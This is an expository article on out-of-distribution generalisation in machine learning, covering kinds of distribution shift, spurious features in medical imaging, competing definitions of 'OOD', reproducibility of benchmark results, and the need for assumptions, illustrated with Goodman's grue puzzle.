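# Out-of-distribution generalisation: the problems of defining it and of reproducing its benchmark results

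## What out-of-distribution generalisation means in practice

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine learning model to keep working on data that differ from its training data. Models need this ability because the data they receive in use rarely match their training data exactly. Hospitals buy new scanners, ecologists move their cameras, and people write product reviews in different ways. Researchers have developed many training methods and benchmarks for the problem, but they disagree on which differences should count and how well a model must handle them to be said to generalise. Many of the reported improvements have also shrunk or disappeared when retested.

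In a typical case from medical imaging, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital, and then tested them on X-rays from a third, the Indiana University network (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking 1). A model trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. In three of five such comparisons, some of which used models trained on a single hospital's X-rays, performance was significantly better on new X-rays from where the model was trained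 than on X-rays from elsewhere.

The gap can be larger. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, reports that a model that detects tumour tissue in microscope images was 93.2% accurate on images from its training hospitals and 70.3% accurate at a new hospital. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which uses the same dataset, describes a training set of 302,436 small patches cut from 30 slides at three hospitals. The in-distribution test patches are close to the training data because they come from the same slides, while the OOD patches come from 10 slides at a different hospital.

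A model's performance can also drop on another dataset from the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 X-ray classifier on two datasets from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first and 0.67 on the second, whose collection ran almost a year longer.

### What ordinary training guarantees

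An example in a dataset is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input, such as an X-ray, and a label, such as "pneumonia". The training distribution $P$ gives the probability of each pair in the source of the training data. The test distribution $Q$ does the same for the data on which somebody tests or uses the model. A loss function $\ell$ scores one prediction, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The risk of a predictor $f$ is its average loss over a whole distribution:

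$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has $P$ itself, only $n$ examples from it. Ordinary training therefore looks for the predictor with the lowest average loss on those examples,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

and this procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

Its justification assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, so that $P = Q$ (the "i.i.d." assumption). If that holds, and the set of candidate predictors is not too rich for the amount of data, a low training error implies, with high probability, a low expected error on new examples. For a finished model evaluated on a separate test set of $n$ examples, with losses between 0 and 1, the probability that the average test loss differs from the true risk by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most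 $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ (Hoeffding's inequality). With ten thousand examples, the measured accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy at least 95% of the time.

But that is the true accuracy under $P$. The bound does not include $Q$, and a bigger test set from the old hospitals only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy at those hospitals. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, define the OOD problem as the case where $Q$ differs from $P$ and is unknown during training. Read literally, this definition includes any difference, which would make nearly every use of a model out-of-distribution. It also does not specify how $Q$ is related to $P$, and some relation is necessary. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call adjusting to new data impossible without assumptions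 about how the distribution changed.

### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors as $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y|x) = P(y)\,P(x|y)$, and the standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which of these factors changes.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes, but the relation between input and label, $P(y|x)$, stays the same. For example, a hospital with older patients takes different scans, but a given scan still indicates the same diagnosis.

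Under *label shift*, the class frequencies $P(y)$ change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still used in January, when far more do.

Under *concept shift*, the relation $P(y|x)$ changes. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of health centres with different annotation policies, so the same image would get a different label in each.

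Real cases do not always fit just one type of shift. When an epidemic makes pneumonia more common, a cough becomes more likely to mean pneumonia, so a pure label shift also changes $P(y|x)$, which was supposed to distinguish concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that some situations fit the usual definitions of both covariate shift and label shift, and adds a condition to separate them. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), the data alone cannot show which of the two has happened, at least under that paper's assumptions.

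So one needs to know how the data were produced. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. It would have changed a dermatologist's label of "suspicious", which is based on the image, but not a biopsy result. In the biopsy case, the disease causes the image's appearance, and a change in how common the disease is produces label shift. Castro and colleagues treat a change of scanner separately, as "acquisition shift", because it alters the image but not the patient's anatomy, whereas *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classifies it as covariate shift.

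The kind of shift matters because the remedies differ. The classical correction weights each training example by $Q(x)/P(x)$ for covariate shift and by $Q(y)/P(y)$ for label shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that methods that work against scanner differences fail when disease prevalence has changed.

Real cases tend to combine several kinds of shift. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays that Zech and colleagues used were portable scans of inpatients, while all those from Indiana were of outpatients. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. The labels also differed in meaning, because the labelling software for Mount Sinai counted a scan as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

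### Spurious features

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. A clear example from the pneumonia study is the small metal marker that radiology technicians place on the patient to show left and right, which looks different from one hospital to another. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, it was right for 99.95% of the NIH scans and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai scans. Most regions of the image were sufficient on their own, even without the marker.

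A third of one hospital's scans are positive and hardly any of the other's are, so a model can score well by recognising which hospital a scan came from. Ranking scans by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set, and recognising the hospital probably explains most of the model's 0.931 as well. On scans from each training hospital separately, the model scored 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH), so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its performance within either. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 looks large mainly because the difference between the two training hospitals inflated the first figure.

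To isolate the effect, the researchers also assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 at the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. ERM does not prevent this, because it minimises average training loss regardless of whether the model lowers that loss by using a hospital marker or a shadow on the lung.

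Whether a feature is spurious depends on the test distribution. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model meant to detect collapsed lungs may learn to rely on the tube. It could pass a test at another hospital that treats patients the same way, but still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department.

The problem persists in networks newer than those of 2018. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), De Jong and colleagues examined ten pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue images for others to build diagnostic tools on. All ten encoded the medical centre strongly, and their output predicted the centre more accurately than the type of cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later analysis by Kömen and colleagues of 20 such models, which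 had robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877, with none fully robust. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports some progress. Extra training against differences in staining and scanning raised the cross-centre robustness score of every model tested, though the scores levelled off at around 0.9.

### Adaptation, generalisation and detection

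Three easily confused research tasks deal with shifted data. In all three, a *domain* is one source or condition of data, such as one hospital, with its own distribution.

In *domain adaptation* the learner has labelled data from the training domains and also some data from the test domain, usually without labels. Unlabelled data can be very informative if we know the kind of shift. For example, the pneumonia model of Lipton and colleagues suddenly flags 5% of patients in January. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that it detects 60% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of healthy patients. Under label shift these two rates are the same in January as in August, so the true January prevalence $q$ must satisfy $0.05 = 0.6q + 0.0004(1-q)$, which gives about 8.3% without any labelled January scans. The calculation is invalid if a new scanner caused the extra positives.

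In *domain generalisation*, the learner has labelled data from several domains but none from the test domain. Any method must therefore rely on something that stays constant across the training hospitals, with no guarantee that it also holds at the next one. Koh and colleagues separate this from *subpopulation shift*, where every test domain occurs in the training data but in different proportions. The usual aim there is to perform well on the group for which the model does worst.

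*OOD detection* has a different goal, which Liu and colleagues describe as recognising unfamiliar inputs and rejecting them, for example by passing them to an expert. These inputs often belong to classes that were absent from training. A detector that sent every Indiana X-ray to a radiologist might do this task perfectly without making any diagnoses. Success at detection is therefore not evidence of OOD generalisation in the sense of correct answers on shifted data.

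### Three ways a result can fail to reproduce

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method beats ERM by four points at an unseen hospital. Someone who doubts this could repeat the training, tune ERM as thoroughly as the new method, or try another hospital. These checks test different things. The gain might recur every time the training is repeated but disappear once ERM is tuned equally, or it might survive both of those checks and disappear at the next hospital.

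A *rerun* repeats the same procedure with new random choices, such as the network's initial weights. On the tumour dataset, Koh and colleagues report 70.3% for ERM, averaged over reruns with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Single runs at 65% and 76% would both be unremarkable, so a four-point gain from one run is very weak evidence of a better method. On their satellite images of land use, the standard deviation was 1.3 points, so the same gain would be stronger evidence.

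An *equal-conditions comparison* gives all methods the same network architecture, data, tuning budget and way of choosing the final model. Without it, a gain that recurs on every rerun may still come from a larger network or a longer search for good settings. This is a practical concern because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that carefully implemented ERM performed as well as methods designed for domain generalisation.

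*Transfer across test sets* concerns whether the finding holds on another OOD test set for the same task. The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained on NIH data alone had an AUC of 0.750 on NIH scans. Its AUC dropped significantly to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, but in Indiana it was 0.725, which was statistically indistinguishable from the NIH figure. If they had tested at only one of these two sites, their conclusion would have depended on which one they chose. The Indiana result is also weak evidence, because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia and the confidence interval ran from 0.644 to 0.807. Some findings do transfer. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranks 20 pathology models by robustness on three benchmarks and gets nearly the same order each time, with a rank correlation of about 0.90.

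## Why "any difference from the training data" does not work as a definition

A useful definition of "out-of-distribution" would distinguish scans taken at a new hospital from new scans taken at the old ones. It would not depend on how well the model performs, since otherwise nobody could ask whether a model generalises out of distribution. Researchers explicitly or implicitly use four candidate definitions, all of which fail on fairly simple cases: the training and test distributions differ, the test point lies outside the region that the training data cover, the test point has low probability density, or the model is unsure or wrong about the test point.

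### The two distributions differ

The survey *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines OOD evaluation data as samples from a distribution that differs from that of the training data. Like the definition by Liu and colleagues, this requires only that $Q \neq P$, however small the difference, so it covers nearly every real test set.

Suppose the pneumonia rate at a hospital rises from 1.0% one year to 1.1% the next. With a million scans from each year, the difference is about seven standard errors, so a statistical test would almost certainly detect it. But nobody would expect a model to perform much worse because of it. Scans of the training hospital's female patients also have a different distribution from scans of all its patients, even though any of the women's scans could have been in the training set.

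The condition also does not distinguish small differences from large ones. The same survey describes OOD samples as differing "significantly" from the training samples, which requires a measure of difference, and choosing one already involves deciding which differences matter. A standard measure is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. Suppose the top-left pixel is black in every training image, and a faulty camera makes it white in every test image and changes nothing else. The event "the top-left pixel is white" has probability 0 under $P$ and 1 under $Q$, so the distance is 1. This is the maximum, so even photographs from another continent cannot score higher. A distance based on how much the pixel values change would handle this case better, but it would treat moving the whole picture slightly to the left as a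 large change.

Researchers also disagree about which distribution has to differ. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) puts the condition on the inputs alone, $p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{ood}}(x)$. If two health centres labelled identical images by different rules, the difference would not count as a shift under this definition, but it would under one based on pairs of input and label. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) reports that new classes clearly count as OOD in research on OOD detection, but that there is no consensus on covariate shift. Some test sets leave out images whose style has changed but whose class has not, and others treat them as OOD.

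Finally, a distribution describes a source of data rather than a single input. One X-ray may belong to "scans from Mount Sinai", "portable scans" and "scans of American adults" at once, and the image itself does not determine which of these is its distribution. The next two candidate definitions avoid this problem because they depend on where the individual test point lies.

### Outside the region that the training data cover

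People often express this idea as a contrast between interpolation (predicting between known points) and extrapolation (predicting beyond them). *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines the two using the *convex hull* of the training points, the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Predicting at a point inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting anywhere else is extrapolation. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) proposes sorting generalisation tasks this way, but concedes that the method becomes useless when the data have more dimensions than there are data points.

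Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of a dataset of realistic size, even if it comes from the same distribution.

A point is outside the convex hull of the training data if it lies further out in some direction than every training point. Suppose we draw a million training points from a standard Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions, where each coordinate is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. A new point from the same distribution lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ from the origin. Along the line from the origin through this new point, the position of each training point is a standard normal variable, and the largest of a million such values is about 5. So the new point is far outside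 the hull. We would need more than $10^{217}$ training points to expect one that far out in the same direction.

Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread uniformly over a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ training points tends to 1 if $N > 2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if $N < 2^{d/2}/d$. As a rough guide, the threshold is about 11 trillion points for $d = 100$. It is about $10^{459}$ for the small colour images of the CIFAR dataset, which have 3,072 pixel values each, but CIFAR has only 50,000 training images.

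Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but this does not keep new images inside the hull of the training data, because the dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space containing the data. For example, if all the data lie on a circle, which is a one-dimensional curve, the hull of any finite sample is a polygon inside the circle, and every new point on the circle falls outside the polygon. Balestriero and colleagues found the same with a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions.

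Most test images also fell outside the hull of the training images when Balestriero and colleagues replaced the pixels with as few as 20 numbers from the representation inside a trained network. The network, pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, converts each image into 512 numbers, of which they kept 10, 20 or 30, chosen at random. With 10 numbers, 92% of the CIFAR test images fell inside the hull, compared with 21% with 20 numbers and 0% with 30. For ImageNet itself, the figures were 90%, 26% and 1%.

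The hull criterion therefore puts ordinary held-out test images, which networks classify well, in the same category as images of something entirely new. It also counts some unrealistic images as in-distribution. For example, the pixel-by-pixel average of two chest X-rays lies inside the hull, although it shows two overlapping ribcages, which no patient has.

One could instead measure how far outside the hull a point lies. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that all test images fall outside, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". Distance is more informative than a yes or no, but it does not show whether the training data are enough to answer a query. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) demonstrates this with a function that repeats each time $u = x^2 + y^2$ grows by $2\pi$. The training data covered values of $u$ from 1 to 4.84, about 0.61 of one cycle.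 Of the test queries further out, 56.3% fell on a part of the cycle that the training data had covered, and a formula inferred from the training data answered these with an error of $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$, which is effectively zero. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training point rejected all of them.

This caution would have been right for neural networks, because a group of six networks had an average error of 4.43 on these queries and 4.21 on the others. So whether a distant query is easy or impossible can depend on whether the learner picks up the repetition.

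### Low probability density

A third candidate definition is that an input is OOD if a model of the training inputs gives it a probability density $p(x)$ below some threshold. A good model should give the double-exposed X-ray a low density, because scanners hardly ever produce such images.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that this confuses a low density with a lack of samples. Their simplest example uses one dimension. The training data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data come from a much narrower one with mean 0 and variance $\varepsilon^2$. The average log density under the (correctly learned) training distribution is

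$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(X)] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \begin{cases} 1/2 & \text{for the training distribution} \\ \varepsilon^2/2 & \text{for the OOD data.}\end{cases}$$

The OOD data have the higher density, because they all lie near the peak. They are a different distribution without being outliers.

The effect is extreme in high dimensions. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the density at distance $r$ from the origin is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so it is highest at the origin. But the volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ grows like $r^{999}$, so the probability of landing in the shell is proportional to $r^{999}e^{-r^2/2}$, which peaks at $r = \sqrt{999} \approx 31.6$. Nearly all samples lie at a distance between 29 and 34, and the chance that a sample lies within 20 of the origin is below $10^{-68}$. Yet the density at the origin is about $10^{217}$ times higher than at a typical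 sample. Zhang and Wischik quote the description of such distributions as "soap bubbles". A density threshold would accept the origin as the most normal input possible, even though samples almost never fall near it.

Something similar happens with real images. Zhang and Wischik discuss an experiment in which Nalisnick and colleagues trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues explained that the house numbers have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance, so their distribution sits inside that of CIFAR-10, like the narrow normal distribution above.

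Requiring a *typical* density, neither too low nor too high, excludes the origin but still accepts the point whose 1,000 coordinates are all exactly 1. That point has a typical density because its distance from the origin is exactly $\sqrt{1000}$, yet nobody would expect 1,000 random numbers to all come out equal. Further tests can catch it, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that different notions of typicality can flag very different inputs, and that choosing among them can be arbitrary.

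Density also depends on which variable describes the data. Suppose a dataset contains squares whose sides are uniformly distributed between 1 and 3 cm. The density is the same for all the squares if they are described by side length, but three times as high for the smallest as for the largest if they are described by area. A density threshold could therefore flag the largest squares under the second description but not the first.

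The choice of description also matters in practice. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) used paragraph-long film reviews as training data and passages of one or two sentences as OOD data. A text's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, so short texts nearly always score higher. Log probability therefore had an AUC near 0 as a detector, which means that it ranked almost every pair of one OOD text and one ordinary review the wrong way round. To catch 95% of the OOD texts, it had to flag close to 100% of the ordinary reviews as well. Averaging over the words instead of summing reduced these false alarms to 17% of the ordinary reviews.

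Zhang and Wischik recommend comparing two densities instead. If $p_{\text{in}}$ describes the training inputs and $p_{\text{out}}$ describes some specified alternative, the likelihood ratio $L(x) = p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is the best possible basis for deciding which of the two an input came from. If a proportion $\alpha$ of inputs come from the alternative, then

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha L(x)}{\alpha L(x) + 1 - \alpha}.$$

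This likelihood ratio does not depend on the data's units. In an example from Li and colleagues, the training data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Flagging points with low density under the true training distribution gives an AUC of only 0.86 because it also flags points far below 0, where OOD data are even rarer than training data. The likelihood ratio flags only high values and gives an AUC of 0.92.

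But this requires knowing $p_{\text{out}}$, which is usually unknown. Flagging low density is the special case where $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant, so that "everything else" is spread evenly over all possible inputs. The density rule therefore also makes an assumption about $p_{\text{out}}$, and that assumption is not very plausible.

### Where the model is unsure or wrong

People also use "out-of-distribution" for whatever a model cannot handle. This definition is circular because it makes "models fail out of distribution" true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. If a model made no errors in Indiana, Indiana would count as in-distribution. Whether an image is OOD would also depend on the model, and could change if someone retrained the same network with a different random seed. The tumour classifier in WILDS misclassified 6.8% of images from its own training hospitals, and all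 of those misclassified images would count as OOD.

Images that are OOD, in the sense of coming from a different dataset, are often not the ones a network misclassifies. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every image from the OOD datasets and accepts every image from the original one. Across two network architectures and 27 OOD datasets, this detector still let errors through, because networks also misclassify some images from the original dataset. For some kinds of shift, it also rejected a large share of the images that the network had classified correctly.

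Uncertainty looks more promising than error because one can measure it without knowing the right answer. Many detectors flag an input if the highest class probability from a classifier is low. Li and colleagues object that these probabilities don't measure whether an input is out of distribution. A classifier for cats and dogs divides all its probability between those two classes. If an aeroplane happens to have features that distinguish cats from dogs, the classifier may give one class a very high probability, and nothing in its training would have discouraged this. Conversely, it can give both classes a probability near one half for a blurry picture from the training distribution.

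They found both kinds of mismatch in networks trained on ImageNet. Some ordinary ImageNet pictures show several objects and so have more than one correct label. The networks were much less certain about these pictures, and uncertainty separated them from images of new classes with an AUC of only about 0.6. Uncertainty also did no better than chance at recognising pictures of striped textures as OOD. Across 14 networks, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the in-distribution images, the methods based on class probabilities accepted over 60% of the OOD images on average.

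One of their language examples is less convincing. They trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and found that it was confident on SNLI, a different dataset with the same task and labels. They count this as a failure to detect OOD data, but the model may have been confident because it was right. Many people would then call this successful generalisation.

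A more refined version of the idea separates two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the data, like the picture with two objects, and more training data would not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is correct. A common estimate is the disagreement among several networks trained separately on the same data. Epistemic uncertainty should grow as inputs get further from the training data, which makes it a candidate for the definition.

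Li and colleagues reply that with unlimited training data from $P$, the learner becomes certain which parameters fit best and its epistemic uncertainty goes to zero, even though inputs from outside $P$ can still occur. When they tested a simple Bayesian classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, it became worse at detecting OOD images as they added training data. The argument applies most clearly to models of this kind, where enough data determine the parameters. If a network has many equally good solutions, their predictions on unfamiliar inputs could continue to differ for much longer as data are added. Even so, the solutions differ only in which known label they assign, and they may all assign the same wrong one.

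Measuring difference in the network's internal features doesn't solve this problem either. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by how far their features were from those of the training images. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network didn't need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog to tell cats from trucks.

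### Naming the relation instead

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, reject the standard definition of OOD data, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They instead distinguish four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They worry that researchers who use one term for all four may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

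Examples of these types are easy to find. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) uses handwritten digits as the original data and the same digits rotated by a fixed angle as OOD data, so the OOD data come from a transformed distribution. The X-rays from Indiana come from a related distribution, which is another source of the same kind of image for the same task. For a classifier of cats and dogs, pictures of everything else form a complement distribution. Images made with a text-to-image generator to test a classifier come from a synthetic distribution.

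The distinction is useful because we want different things from a model in these cases. A rotated 4 and an X-ray from Indiana both have correct labels that the model could give, so measuring accuracy makes sense. An aeroplane has no correct label among "cat" and "dog", so the best a model can do is decline to answer. With synthetic images, it also matters whether a good score is evidence of good performance on images that people will encounter.

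However, naming the type of shift does not fully specify it. Rotating a digit by 10 degrees leaves its label unchanged, but a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9. Two people could report results on "transformed digits" for tasks of very different difficulty, and in one of those tasks some digits may have no correct answer.

Farquhar and Gal therefore also provide a template for stating the scope of the shift a paper considers, which is much more informative than saying the model was tested out of distribution. For the pneumonia study in the previous section, the statement might read: "We trained on X-rays from two hospitals and tested on X-rays from a third. The task was the same, but the share of inpatients, the rate of pneumonia and the labelling method differed. We measured how well the model ranked patients, and we do not claim that the result holds at other hospitals."

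### No natural cut-off

The rotated digits are in-distribution at 0 degrees, and most people would call them OOD at 90 degrees, but there is no particular angle at which they become OOD.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Its examples come from existing benchmarks, which usually count an image as OOD if its label is missing from the training set. An "African bush elephant" can be OOD by that rule for a model that has learned "African elephant", and a picture labelled "athlete" can be OOD even if it shows a T-shirt, which is one of the training classes.

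Their benchmark, IS-OOD, replaces the yes-or-no question with two scales. One measures *semantic shift*, a change in what the image shows, and the other measures *covariate shift*, which here mostly means a change of style. They used CLIP, a model that gives similar representations to matching images and texts. They wrote descriptions in which only the object or only the style changed, and used these to learn how to split CLIP's representation into content and style parts. For each part, they then measured how far each test image was from its tenth-nearest neighbour in the training set. They divided each scale into eight levels, which gives 64 groups of images.

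Long and colleagues tested eight OOD detectors, all using the same ImageNet classifier. For most of them, AUC rose by nearly 40% between the lowest and the highest level of semantic shift. For six of the eight, the correlation between AUC and level was 0.97 or 0.98. If performance had stayed flat and then jumped at one boundary, the correlation could not have exceeded 0.87, so there was no sign of a natural cut-off. A benchmark built from more distant classes will therefore show better detection even if the detector has not improved.

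The effect of style was less consistent. On real photographs, a larger change of style made nearly all the detectors slightly worse at finding OOD images. On generated images with more dramatic styles, such as papercuts, it made many of them better, probably because they reacted to the style itself. For a detector based on nearest neighbours, the correlation between AUC and style shift was −0.93 on the real photographs and 0.92 on the generated images.

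Measuring degrees of difference is an improvement, but it still requires choices. Long and colleagues chose the boundaries between levels. They also use CLIP as a "referee", assuming it was trained on enough data to represent all the images accurately, though they acknowledge that it matches texts and images imperfectly. A different model could put the same image at a different level.

### Whether a loose word does any harm

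Someone might object that this problem of definition matters little. Many useful words have no exact definition, and doctors can treat a high fever without agreeing on the temperature at which "high" begins. If every paper states its training and test data, readers can see what kind of shift it studied, whether or not they call it out-of-distribution.

This is partly right. A hospital that wants to know whether a model works on scans from Indiana can read the result for Indiana without settling the definition. Disagreements about what counts as OOD are also less serious if papers state which view they take. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors, states that an ideal system should be robust to covariate shift and should identify semantic shift, so even readers who disagree can understand its scores.

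A definition this broad causes problems when people draw general conclusions from results on particular datasets. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) examined detection methods that their inventors had claimed were better than earlier ones. On a standard set of 16 pairs of training and OOD datasets, none of the methods was inherently better than the others. The original papers identified the selected datasets they had used, but they claimed an improvement in "OOD detection" generally, and that claim turned out to be wrong. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the problem may be too broad and that researchers should study more specific versions of it.

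A loose definition of OOD can also obscure a conflict between detecting new classes and classifying known classes accurately under covariate shift. *Outlier exposure* trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on images from outside its classes. Li and colleagues found that it improved the detection of new classes on most of their benchmarks. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes that had undergone covariate shift. If both tasks count as OOD, it would be true to report either that outlier exposure improves OOD performance or that it damages it.

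The same confusion affects how people interpret detectors. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined", because some researchers want to find new classes and others want to find likely failures. In one of their examples, three detectors each scored an image as more familiar than 99% of the images from new classes. After a modest covariate shift that changed neither the correct label nor the network's prediction, the figures fell to 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4%. This drop is a mistake if the goal is to find new classes, but it might be welcome if the goal is to detect any change in the input.

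So a paper needs to name its datasets, but that is not enough. "We tested at another hospital" identifies the test data, but not which differences between the hospitals mattered. Ahmed and Courville (2020) argue in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* that the OOD data of practical interest are those that differ in meaning for a specified context. A new breed of dog matters to a system that identifies breeds, but not to one that only has to tell dogs from cars. Using "OOD" loosely is harmless only if a paper also states what changed, what stayed the same and what the model was supposed to do about the change, and then limits its conclusions to shifts of that kind.

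## What must be assumed when there is one training distribution

No learning method works on every possible test distribution, so a paper has to state what stayed the same between the training and test data. The training data alone cannot show what that is.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with a neural network that learns to tell cats from dogs in photos. In every training photo, the top-left pixel happens to be red. The network then receives a photo in which that pixel is yellow. Let $x$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $y$ be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The intended rule outputs $x$. Another rule outputs $x \oplus y$, where $\oplus$ is "exclusive or" (XOR), which equals 1 when exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is 1. The XOR rule is right whenever the pixel is red and wrong whenever it is yellow.

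Both rules fit the training photos perfectly, and a million more photos with a red pixel would not help to choose between them. A neural network can also represent the XOR rule nearly as easily as the intended one.

### Why no learner succeeds everywhere

The same problem arises for any learner, by the following argument for tasks with two possible labels:

1. The training data contain labels only for inputs that the training distribution produces.
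2. For any rule that fits these data, there is another rule that gives the same labels to those inputs and the opposite label to every other input.
3. The test distribution may consist entirely of those other inputs.
4. The learner receives the same data whichever of the two rules is true, so it produces the same predictor in both cases.
5. On each test input, this predictor is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more, which is no better than flipping a coin.

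A larger network or training set does not change this. To do better, one must rule out some of the possible true rules in advance, restrict the possible test distributions, or give the learner labelled test examples. The last option changes the task, so the ordinary case requires assumptions about the rules or the distributions.

The claim "this model generalises out of distribution" is therefore incomplete unless it names a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of test distributions and a tolerated error $\varepsilon$. The complete claim is that $R_Q(h) \le \varepsilon$ for every $Q$ in $\mathcal{Q}$, where $h$ is the learned rule. No learner can guarantee this if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution. In *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021) complain that the literature is confused about whether a learner must do well on any new task in an environment or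 only on one specified task. This is a disagreement about how large $\mathcal{Q}$ should be.

### Grue

Aaronson and his co-authors connect their example to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. In their version, something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter, and "bleen" if it is blue until then and green thereafter. All the evidence that emeralds are green is equally good evidence that they are grue, but the two hypotheses make different predictions for 2030. The date has the same role as the pixel, because all the observations so far were made before it.

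The usual reply is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler hypothesis, which here means the one in which emeralds don't change colour on a particular date. Goodman answered that simplicity depends on one's basic concepts. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", and would find it needlessly complicated.

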